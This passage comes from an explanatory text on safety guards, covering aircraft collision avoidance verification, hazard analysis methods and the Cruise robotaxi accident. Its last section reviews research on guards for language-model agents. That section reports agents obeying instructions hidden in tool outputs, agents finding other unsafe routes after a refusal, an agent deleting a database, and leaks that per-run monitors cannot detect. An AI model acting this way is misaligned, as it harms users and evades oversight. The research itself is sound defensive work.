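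*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS II works. The system extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines to estimate when they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If the time and the distance are both small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough. Engineers have added many special rules to handle sensor errors, slow pilots and changes of direction.

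The rules assume that pilots respond as expected. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and the other received one to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, so both aircraft descended and collided. The rules also produce many unnecessary alerts. In some situations, more than 80 percent of alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

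ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed as a successor to TCAS II, replaces most of the earlier system's rules with a table of scores. The designers supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and assign a penalty to each bad outcome, very large for a near collision and small for an alert. A computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards one time step at a time, calculating and storing the expected penalty for every possible piece of advice in each situation. In flight, the system estimates the situation once a second and looks up the scores.

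Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If the chance of a near collision is 0.05 percent without an alert and 0.01 percent with one, the expected penalty is 0.5 for staying silent and 1.1 for alerting, so the system stays silent. If the chances are 0.5 and 0.1 percent, the expected penalties are 5 and 2, so the system alerts the pilot. The table is therefore designed to allow some risk in return for fewer interruptions.

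An early version of the table took about ten minutes to calculate and occupied about 300 megabytes. In simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, it cut the risk of a near collision by 47 percent compared with TCAS and gave 40 percent fewer alerts. But it gave 38 percent more alerts when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the model did not include that procedure. This model error is less serious than the one that made the cart's safety filter fail on a wet floor, because it distracts the crew instead of causing a crash.

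EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, published later figures for Europe in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). It simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and with the current version of TCAS II.

| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS II |
|---|---|
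| Safety benefit when pilots follow the advice | 16 to 24 percent greater |
| Safety benefit when one pilot doesn't | About 47 percent greater |
| Number of alerts that advise a manoeuvre | About 60 percent lower |
| Very close encounters that trigger such an alert | 85 percent, compared with 97 |

EUROCONTROL found that the missing alerts in the last row occurred only when the aircraft approached each other very slowly, and that they didn't reduce safety in the simulations. TCAS II was slightly better than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa and monitoring it in service, partly because the simulated encounters were based on past traffic.

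These comparisons are strong evidence that an optimized model can beat hand-written rules, at least in simulation, but they aren't an operating record like that of Auto GCAS. Mid-air collisions between airliners are so rare that comparing two systems by counting accidents could take decades.

The pilot's response matters more than the choice between the two systems. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) calculated that TCAS II leaves 1.59 percent of the original risk of a near collision if both pilots follow its advice, and 9.61 percent, about six times as much, if one of them doesn't. Auto GCAS flies the manoeuvre itself, so it doesn't depend on the pilot's response. This is the only way to save an unconscious pilot.

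### Checking 648 billion situations

The ACAS X table is too large for anyone to inspect, so Jeannin and colleagues checked it against a separate set of formulas that they could prove correct. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the method:

1. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other.
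2. For each piece of advice, they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advice always prevents a near collision.
3. They confirmed with a machine-checked proof that the regions were correct.
4. They compared the regions with the table's advice at each of its 648,591,384,375 grid points.

The last step needed only simple arithmetic at each point, because the proof had already covered all the future paths. But it took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

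With an assumed pilot delay of three seconds, about 15 billion points, or 2.3 percent of the total, were counterexamples. At each one, the table's advice was outside its safe region, although other advice would have been provably safe. The remaining 97.7 percent included points where no available advice met the conditions, so they were not all safe.

One of the published examples has an aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart, closing at 180 feet per second, and will pass in about 22 seconds. If neither pilot reacts, the first aircraft climbs past the other's altitude early and passes about 1,020 feet above it. The table's advice is "Do Not Climb", and following it causes a near collision. The pilot levels off after gaining 155 feet, the other aircraft descends 1,111 feet, and they pass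 with only about 66 feet between them vertically.

Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet. The developers had found the same kind of fault through simulation and were correcting it in the next revision.

Most of the other counterexamples were less serious, because the first analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the advice forever. But ACAS X can change its advice every second, and it sometimes waits to avoid disturbing the crew. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore looked for advice that no later advice could reliably correct. Depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration, they found between 32 million and 899 million points with such advice, at most 0.14 percent of the table.

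In one of these cases, an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and a second aircraft 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. The table advises the lower aircraft to keep descending. The fastest descent the table can advise is 2,500 feet per minute, so the lower aircraft can't get out of the way by descending faster. Advising a climb at the start would have prevented the near collision.

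Jeannin and colleagues turned the counterexamples into test encounters and gave them to the developers. They also discussed adding the safe regions to ACAS X itself, for instance by checking its final advice and replacing any that was unsafe. This would put a small, provable guard on top of the large table, like the checker in Sha's sorting example.

The comparison covered only the grid points, while the real system also interpolates between them and adjusts its scores for the ground and other equipped aircraft. It also assumed perfect sensing and an intruder flying in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later removed the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder might make the worst possible move. They still need to assume a limit on how hard the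 intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and offers a method that derives a safe region automatically. When the developers recalculate the scores in the table, the formulas for the safe regions still apply, and only the comparison has to be rerun.

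### When stopping means falling

Aircraft guards have a reliable escape manoeuvre in most situations. A guard on a humanoid robot may not have one, because the robot falls over if the guard cuts power to its motors, as a two-wheeled balancing robot does.

Rodney Brooks, whose first mobile robot had a simple halt reflex, discussed this danger in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Two-legged robots stay upright by putting a lot of energy into quick leg movements, and in a fall that energy can go into whatever a limb hits. A robot with twice the height and the same proportions has eight times the mass and a centre of mass twice as high, so a fall from standing releases 16 times as much energy. Brooks advised people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking humanoid.

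A rough calculation gives a similar distance if the robot is modelled as a uniform rod 1.7 metres tall with a mass of 70 kilograms. A fall from upright releases about 580 joules, and the head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. If the robot is leaning by 5 degrees when the power goes off, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.9 metres in that time. To stay out of reach, they have to be at least 1.9 + 1.7 = 3.6 metres away when the guard acts.

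Cutting the power is therefore safe only if the surrounding area is empty. The guard has to detect this, or a fence has to ensure it. The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot keeps its balance, sits or kneels, and only then loses power. This is gentler, but the balance controller has to work during the emergency, so it becomes part of the safety function and needs a matching integrity level. If the balance controller has failed, a controlled stop isn't available.

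In 2025, an ISO working group was in the early stages of drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Manufacturers had no finished standard written for this problem. That year, Agility Robotics announced a version of its warehouse humanoid Digit with a controlled stop, but it still kept the robot in work areas away from people. 1X instead made its home robot NEO light, at about 30 kilograms. NEO is about as tall as the robot in the calculation but would release less than half as much energy in a fall. Neither approach makes it safe to cut the power when someone is standing next to the robot.

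### Different models, different blind spots

The three kinds of machine need different amounts of prediction, and engineers check them in different ways.

| Guard | Model it needs | How engineers check it | What it can't sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Terrain map and the jet's recovery path | Test dives and reviews of real saves | Obstacles missing from the map |
| ACAS X | Probable movements of both aircraft and both pilots' responses | Simulation, plus proofs compared with the table | What the pilots intend to do |
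| Controlled stop on a humanoid | The robot's balance, its contact with the floor and nearby people | Fall tests, and analysis of the balance controller | A slippery patch before the foot touches it |

Auto GCAS has the easiest prediction problem, because terrain doesn't move and the guard itself flies the recovery. ACAS X has to allow for two pilots, and its advantage over TCAS II was greatest in the simulations where one of them didn't cooperate. A humanoid's guard has to predict contact forces that change with every step, and the people nearby may move as well.

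Evidence is easier to collect for humanoids in one respect, because a fall is hard to miss. A manufacturer could log every fall, the hours the robot had walked and the distance to the nearest person. These records would give a failure rate and a measure of exposure, neither of which a list of saves provides.

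## Studies of hazard analysis and the systems-theoretic critique

A guard's trigger covers only hazards someone foresaw, so its protection depends on the list of hazards its designers used. Engineers have established methods for making such lists, but one prominent critic argues that these methods miss a class of accidents.

### How engineers list hazards

A warehouse robot that carries shelves might have navigation software that drives its motors and a separate guard that applies the brakes when a laser scanner detects anything within a set distance.

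In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each part could fail, why, and how that would affect the whole robot. For example, a broken cable could cut off the scanner's data, and the robot might drive into someone. Analysts often score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

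This ranking can mislead. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker posing as one of the car's sensors was given the highest possible severity but scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, less than the 18 for a broken warning display.

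Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with an accident, such as the robot hitting a person, and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose the robot has two stop relays, either of which can apply the brakes. The tree would show that a failed scanner or worn brakes could cause the accident alone, but that a stuck relay would matter only if the other relay stuck too. FMEA can miss that combination because the analyst considers one cause at a time.

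In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team of five or six people goes through the design and asks how the system could deviate from it. Prompts such as "more", "less" and "late" guide the discussion. When the team applies "late" to the robot's stop command, they ask what could delay the brakes.

### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that methods based on component failure overlook accidents in which no component fails. Two parts can each meet their specification and still cause harm together. Software makes such accidents more likely because it carries out its instructions even in situations its programmers never considered.

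Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Regulators, managers, operators and software must each keep the level below them within safe limits, and they need feedback to do so. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate. Safety is therefore a property of the whole control structure, and checking the scanner, the brakes and the software separately cannot establish it.

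This is a serious problem for a guard that engineers add near the end of a project. These engineers usually adopt the original designers' assumptions about where people walk, how much the robot carries and when it is safe to move again. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the main controller and the guard can both fail in the same way, even if they share no hardware or code.

### STPA on a warehouse robot

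STPA, the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP, has four steps. For the warehouse robot, they might go as follows:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injury, and the hazard is that the robot moves while someone is in its way or underneath it.
2. Draw the control structure. A shift manager sets the robot's speed and routes, the navigation software commands the motors, and the guard can stop the robot and later release it. The scanner gives feedback to both the software and the guard.
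3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, not to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to end it too soon or too late.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could happen, including when every part works correctly.

The third step might give these results for the guard's stop command.

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
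| Not given? | The guard doesn't stop the robot when someone steps into its path |
| Given? | The guard stops the robot in front of a fire exit during an evacuation |
| Given too late? | The guard brakes when the person is already within the stopping distance |
| Ended too soon? | The guard releases the robot while someone is lying in front of it |

A list of component failures would probably miss the following accident. Suppose the scanner's beam sweeps the warehouse 30 centimetres above the floor. A worker trips in front of the robot, and the guard stops it. The worker is lying below the beam, so the scanner reports a clear path. The guard releases the brakes, as its specification requires, and the robot drives over the worker even though every part has worked correctly.

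An FMEA might include the entry "scanner doesn't detect a person", but the analyst would probably give a cause such as a dirty lens. The usual remedy, a self-test that detects dirt, wouldn't help the worker on the floor.

STPA requires the analyst to ask when it would be dangerous to end a stop. One safeguard is to have a person check the floor and restart the robot, much as ISO's draft machinery standard requires a deliberate restart after a light curtain stops a machine. But someone would have to do this every time a passing trolley stopped the robot. A good HAZOP team could find the same hazard by asking about a stop that is too short, though both methods depend on someone thinking of a worker lying on the floor.

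### What the comparisons found

Sulaman and colleagues tested whether STPA finds more hazards in practice than FMEA, using a collision avoidance system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier study. Another, with 20 years of industry experience, then applied FMEA to the same documents without reviewing the earlier results. Both took as long as they needed and afterwards estimated that they had spent about the same time.

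STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, of which 30 were distinct. Sulaman and colleagues report that both methods found 13, only STPA found 9, and only FMEA found 8. However, their detailed comparison matches those 13 FMEA hazards to only 11 from STPA, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to cover two FMEA hazards each. This leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found. On that count, STPA found 73 percent of the 30 hazards and FMEA found 63 percent.

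Each method found hazards that the other missed, so neither list was complete. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. FMEA found half of STPA's hazards (11 of 22). If it also found half of all the hazards, its 19 imply a total of 38. The two methods found 30 between them, which leaves eight that both missed. This estimate is too low if the same hazards are easy for both methods to find, and too high if the methods tend to find different kinds.

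The results give Leveson's critique only limited support. Two of the hazards found only by STPA involved interactions between components, while none of those found only by FMEA did. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as delayed messages. But Sulaman and colleagues found almost the same number of software hazards with each method, although software is supposed to be one of STPA's main strengths.

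Neither method found any hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this was because the system needs little human input. But the driver can take over the braking, which turns off the automatic system for that encounter. The driver might then brake too gently, which seems an obvious hazard to consider.

With one analyst per method, differences in the results could also come from the analysts. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, reduced this problem by having 21 students use STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Three groups of seven analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS. Each group used a different method for each system, with two hours of training and two hours for the analysis. The students had to list software safety requirements, the rules the software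 must follow to avoid hazards.

| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The shares in the first column add up to 100 percent. Either no two methods found the same requirement, which is unlikely, or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted shared requirements more than once. The column therefore shows how much each method produced, not how complete its list was. STPA users also took longer than FMEA users and listed only about 10 percent more requirements per minute.

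The share of requirement types that each method found is a better measure of completeness. Even STPA missed 30 percent of the types that the three methods found between them, and there may have been others that nobody found. These students were beginners working for two hours, so a professional team would probably do better, but professionals also left large gaps in the comparison on the car system.

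Other studies favour STPA more strongly. Sulaman and colleagues describe an analysis of a new air traffic procedure that found 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. They also describe an analysis of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, in which STPA found all the causes in the existing fault trees and some new ones. However, they note that people involved in developing STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. A second team might also find something new with any method, just by looking again. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each of a system's functions goes wrong.

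The evidence is probably strong enough to justify using STPA alongside an older method, but not instead of one. In the car study, dropping FMEA would have removed eight hazards from the list.

### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

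The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human driver in the next lane hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles (30 kilometres) per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

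The second movement came from a fallback rule. After a collision, the software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where the car was struck and how severe the impact seemed. In some cases the car stayed where it was, and in others it pulled over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic.

Cruise's designers had foreseen that the car might fail to recognise a person, so the rule treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable road user. Exponent found that the car's difficulty classifying the pedestrian did not affect its response after the collision. The software got her position wrong because she was so low and so close that the laser sensors could detect only a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. It registered the collision as an impact to the side of the car, and the car began pulling over instead of making an emergency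 stop.

A further error then set the car moving. The car was already in the outermost lane, as the rule required, but its map was wrong about the edge of that lane, so the software looked for another place to stop.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that, under the rule, the car could pull over when it should stay still after hitting a pedestrian who was "positioned low on the ground" in its path. The recall covered 950 copies of the software. Cruise stated that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also investigated whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians in general.

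Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. This fits Leveson's critique well, although the map did contain an error. The fallback rule relied on the same object tracking as the rest of the driving system, so when the tracking lost the pedestrian's position, the rule had no independent way to find her.

Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, after hitting a pedestrian, the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already dragging her by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

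A better hazard analysis might have found the problem, because the dangerous state was much easier to foresee than the exact sequence of events. Someone could end up under a car after many kinds of collision, and an analyst using STPA would have had to ask when pulling over would be dangerous. Few people would list a pedestrian flying over another car, and according to Koopman, Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash. The question about pulling over is easier to answer after the accident, so the case supports STPA but doesn't prove that it would have worked.

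### How practice drifts away from the assumptions

A good hazard list can also go out of date within a few years as the work changes. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argues that workers look for ways to save effort while managers press them to save money. Each resulting change is small and usually sensible, but together the changes move the work towards the limit of what is safe.

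Backup protection can hide this movement. If a plant has several layers of defence and someone weakens one, nothing visible happens, because the others still work. Whether it is safe to weaken a layer depends on what other people, possibly in different departments, have done to the rest.

Suppose the guard on the warehouse robot brakes when something is 1 metre ahead. The robot travels at 1.2 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows at 1.2 metres per second squared, so it stops in 0.84 metres. To meet a delivery target, the operations manager raises the speed to 1.3 metres per second, which increases the stopping distance to 0.96 metres. Meanwhile, the maintenance manager postpones a brake service, and the brakes lose a tenth of their strength. At the old speed, the robot would still stop in 0.91 metres. With both changes it needs 1.04 metres, and the guard can no longer prevent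 a collision with someone standing still. Each manager could have checked their own change and found it safe.

Rasmussen finds this pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster in Belgium, where different parts of the organisation had separately affected the ship's load, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure. He argues that removing the final mistake in such a case would only have delayed the accident, because some other ordinary variation would eventually have set it off.

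That is hard to verify. Rasmussen's main examples, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, all ended in accidents, so they can't show how many organisations drifted just as far without an accident, or noticed the drift and reversed it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, which shows that the explanation is consistent but not how common the drift is.

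The same kind of pressure can shape a guard before anyone uses it. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stalled cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests this may have encouraged a design that pulled over without waiting for help.

Rasmussen doubts that larger safety margins solve the problem, since people tend to adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only as long as they keep running. The more promising approach is to make the limit visible to the people approaching it. The robot's guard could do this easily by recording the distance the robot travels in every emergency stop and alerting both managers when that distance gets close to 1 metre.

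### Guards that need a shorter list

No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete. STPA can show that the analysts asked every standard question about every command in their diagram, but not that the diagram includes every command or that the analysts thought of every circumstance. Schneider's warning about hidden ways to send a message describes the same difficulty in software. The inspection at Darlington also couldn't reveal a hazard missing from the specification.

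A safety layer can avoid this by guarding against a dangerous condition instead of its causes. The warehouse robot might go too fast because of a software bug, a steep ramp, a faulty motor controller or an intruder on the network. A guard that measures the speed and cuts the power above a limit covers all of these, including causes nobody has thought of. Its designers only need to foresee that excessive speed is dangerous. Limiting speed also limits the harm from many other mistakes, because halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter.

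The Cruise accident includes an example of this. As the car dragged the pedestrian, one of its wheels turned at a different rate from the others. A check on the car's ability to drive normally detected the mismatch and stopped the car. The check had no information about the person under the car, but according to Koopman it may have prevented the car from dragging her as far as 100 feet (30 metres). But it took about four seconds to act. A speed limit wouldn't have helped, because the car's speed of 7.7 miles per hour was already slow for traffic.

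A simpler rule, to stay still after any collision until a person gives permission to move, could have prevented the dragging altogether. The car had correctly detected a collision but misjudged where it happened. This rule wouldn't have needed the location, the type of object or the map. Staying put isn't always safe, since a car could stop on a railway crossing, so somebody has to be able to respond quickly. But in San Francisco, the car had stopped with a wheel on the woman's legs, and rescuers asked Cruise's remote staff to keep it there while they freed her.

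ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, sets out a process for finding hazards that no simple condition covers. It deals with harm from systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then use analysis, testing and monitoring on the road to find unknown hazards, so that they can fix them or restrict where the vehicle drives.

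This process finds common hazards much faster than rare ones. Cruise estimated that its fallback rule could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. If such events happen at random, that much driving had about a 39 percent chance of revealing the problem at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about a 5 percent chance at one per 100 million.

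## What research on software agents shows

A software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by using other programs, called tools. A tool call is a request to one of these tools, such as to send an email, move money or delete a file. Engineers can put a guard between the agent and its tools, much as a light curtain's circuit sits between a press's controls and its clutch. The simplest kind is a per-action guard, which evaluates each tool call without reference to earlier events.

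Such a guard can be as small and separate as the one on a press. For example, a $100 cap on each payment still applies after someone replaces the language model. The comparison with machines is weaker in other respects.

### How a tool call differs from a moving machine

A guard on a payment tool receives the exact amount and account number in each call, whereas a light curtain can miss a hand because its lens is dirty. But the call doesn't show who gave the instruction behind it. *What Can Be Enforced?* reports a test with 123 pairs of tool calls. In each pair, the calls and the instructions behind them were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from text that a tool had returned. Only the user has the authority to give instructions, so a guard that checks the call alone has to guess which one to block. Language models that also read the context did better if they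 were large enough. One with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 97 percent of pairs, one with 3 billion in 56 percent, and one with half a billion in 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

Time is much less of a problem for software agents than for machines. A software guard can hold a payment until a person has looked at it, so it can block the harmful event itself instead of an earlier sign of it. Still, some guards that use a language model to reason about each call take about 6 seconds per call, which would add 20 minutes to a task with 200 calls.

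Refusing a call is usually a good safe state because it leaves everything unchanged. But a refusal halfway through a task can leave the user worse off. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the guard then refuses the new booking, the customer has no flight. Once a call has gone through, there may be no safe state left to reach, as happened when an agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS.

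The biggest difference from robots is that no physical law limits the harm a software agent's call can cause. The harm a robot arm can do depends on its mass and speed, so engineers can work out the worst case from a few measurements. A command that deletes one file and a command that deletes a whole disk may differ by one character and take the same time to send. People have to set any limits themselves, for example by giving the agent a read-only account or keeping a backup it can't reach. A prepaid card holding $500 is probably the closest software equivalent of a weak motor, because the agent can't spend more than $500 whatever it does.

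### Rules that a guard can decide exactly

*What Can Be Enforced?* uses the example of an assistant that sends emails and payments for a user. One rule sets a cumulative limit on how much the assistant may send each recipient per day, with a separate running total for each. Another rule forbids the assistant from sending anything after the user withdraws permission, which takes one bit of memory to enforce.

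The paper's theorem about guards on irreversible actions also covers guards with a limited kind of memory, and the proof is much like the one for exact monitors. Such a guard can enforce exactly those safety policies whose compliant histories it can recognise with that memory. A guard that can store names but can't add therefore can't enforce the daily cap.

More memory makes the rules harder to analyse. Engineers would like a program that checks whether a set of rules could ever block anything, since a rule that never fires is probably a mistake. Such a program exists for caps and quotas, where counters only go up and the guard compares them with fixed numbers. If the rules can raise, lower and test for zero two counters, no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

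Exact rules can work well in practice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four of them on an agent serving simulated airline customers. Each rule checked a proposed change against the airline's database before the change went through. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. Without the rules, 78 percent of the agent's failures left wrong records and produced no error message, so nobody reading the transcript would have noticed them.

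The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It completed 29.6 percent of 250 attempts correctly without the rules and 42.0 percent with them. A repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent got right five times out of five rose from 8 to 26 percent.

Some of the four rules were much better than others. Reddy and colleagues checked whether each block was correct by comparing the blocked change with a reference solution.

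| Rule | Changes blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Follow the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation rule. In a version with five rules, it was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate, but the drop was just 2 points, so it isn't clear that this rule alone accounts for the full 12-point gain. The baggage rule was right in only 5 percent of its interventions. It was as simple and predictable as the others, but whoever wrote it got the policy wrong, much as a shutdown system can follow a specification with the wrong pressure limit.

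The cancellation rule was especially useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in 16 of 16 attempts with the rules in place, and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The rule checks only the database, not the conversation, so the customer's false information can't affect its result.

The rules also seemed to help an agent running on a better model, gpt-5.2. It succeeded in 61.2 percent of attempts without them and 71.6 percent with them, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat this test, and the true gain could be close to zero. The rules didn't help in a simulated shop whose tools already checked the policy. Successes fell from 40 to 37 of 64, mainly because a faulty rule blocked requests that the agent had already corrected.

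Enforcing some exact rules requires a running total. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which the user had agreed to a limited total amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but in 22 of 60 runs the total exceeded that limit. A guard that compared each call with the purpose of the task only reduced the violations to 20, while a guard with a cumulative limit prevented them all.

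That zero was nearly certain, because the guard enforced the same limit the researchers used to count violations. The guard also blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs, which is more informative. A second agent, based on another model, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so whether a guard is needed depends on the agent as well as the task.

### Rules that need a judge

The assistant's third rule is that it may not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The guard can look up the recipient on the list, but no counter can determine whether a message contains personal data. "Sam is away on Thursdays for treatment" contains no number or address for a filter to find, but it reveals something about Sam's health. The guard has to rely on a judge, usually another language model, to score the message. The theorem about memory still applies only if the judge is always right.

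Since the judge will sometimes be wrong, the designer has to choose a threshold. A low threshold blocks more harmless messages, and a high one lets more harmful ones through. The chance of missing at least one violation grows with the number of attempts. If a judge misses 5 percent of violations and an agent attempts ten in one task, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, if the errors are independent.

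*What Can Be Enforced?* tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones. For one of the better judges, a threshold meant to miss at most 10 percent of harmful instructions missed 1 percent but blocked 78 percent of the ordinary ones. When the target was 5 percent, the method blocked everything, whichever judge it used. The main reason is the shortage of examples. Each calibration had only 17 or 18 harmful instructions, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5 percent miss rate. Good judges could therefore do better than these figures suggest, but that would require collecting many more examples of the harm.

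Tests on recorded text also can't predict what an agent will do after a refusal. *What Can Be Enforced?* therefore ran a small agent, with and without a guard, through 949 tasks in which it might obey harmful instructions hidden in the data it read.

| Guard | Calls blocked | Harmful outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |
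| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |

The stricter guard reduced harmful outcomes by 91 percent, but it did so by refusing three in four of the agent's calls. Completed tasks fell by only 29 percent, so it wasn't refusing calls at random. Still, few people would keep a guard that refuses so many. The milder guard's improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Both guards also caused some harm. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the stricter guard prevented 34 harmful outcomes, but 5 others occurred in tasks that had ended safely without it, presumably because the agent tried something else after a refusal.

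*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a more extreme case. A guard blocked 94 percent of an agent's unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5 percent of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, and the reviewers rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low. In the airline experiment, by contrast, blocking raised the success rate, possibly because the rules gave the agent a reason with each refusal, which helped it find an allowed alternative. Even then, the agent sometimes got stuck, and in one task it kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

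### Misuse that shows only across two runs

Even a perfect judge would miss some harms if it looked at one run at a time. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that arranges meetings and may share when the user is free, but not why she is busy. In one run, a busy hour is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers ten o'clock. In another, the same hour is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers eleven. Both times are free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable by itself. But the assistant's choice depends on something it wasn't allowed to reveal, and a colleague who knew its habits could work out which kind of appointment the user had.

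The rule can be written as a condition on any two runs r and s:

if task(r) = task(s) and allowed(r) = allowed(s), then disclosed(r) = disclosed(s)

Here "allowed" means the part of the calendar that may influence the answer, and "disclosed" means what the assistant sends out. A single run always meets this condition, because it has the same task, allowed information and disclosure as itself. Flagging a single run is therefore always a false alarm, so a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. Schneider's argument about programs that leak a salary relies on the same fact.

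Pandey and colleagues then showed such a case to nine language models acting as judges. Each judged ten variations of the scheduling task three times, approving or blocking one step at a time. Eight never blocked anything in 30 attempts, and the ninth blocked a step in 3, about as often as it blocked harmless runs. All nine blocked an obviously forbidden email every time, so the misses weren't simply due to leniency. When the researchers showed them both runs together, eight judges flagged the problem 30 times out of 30, and the other flagged it 17 times. All ten variations came from one small scheduling case, so the experiment illustrates the theorem well but doesn't measure how common such leaks are.

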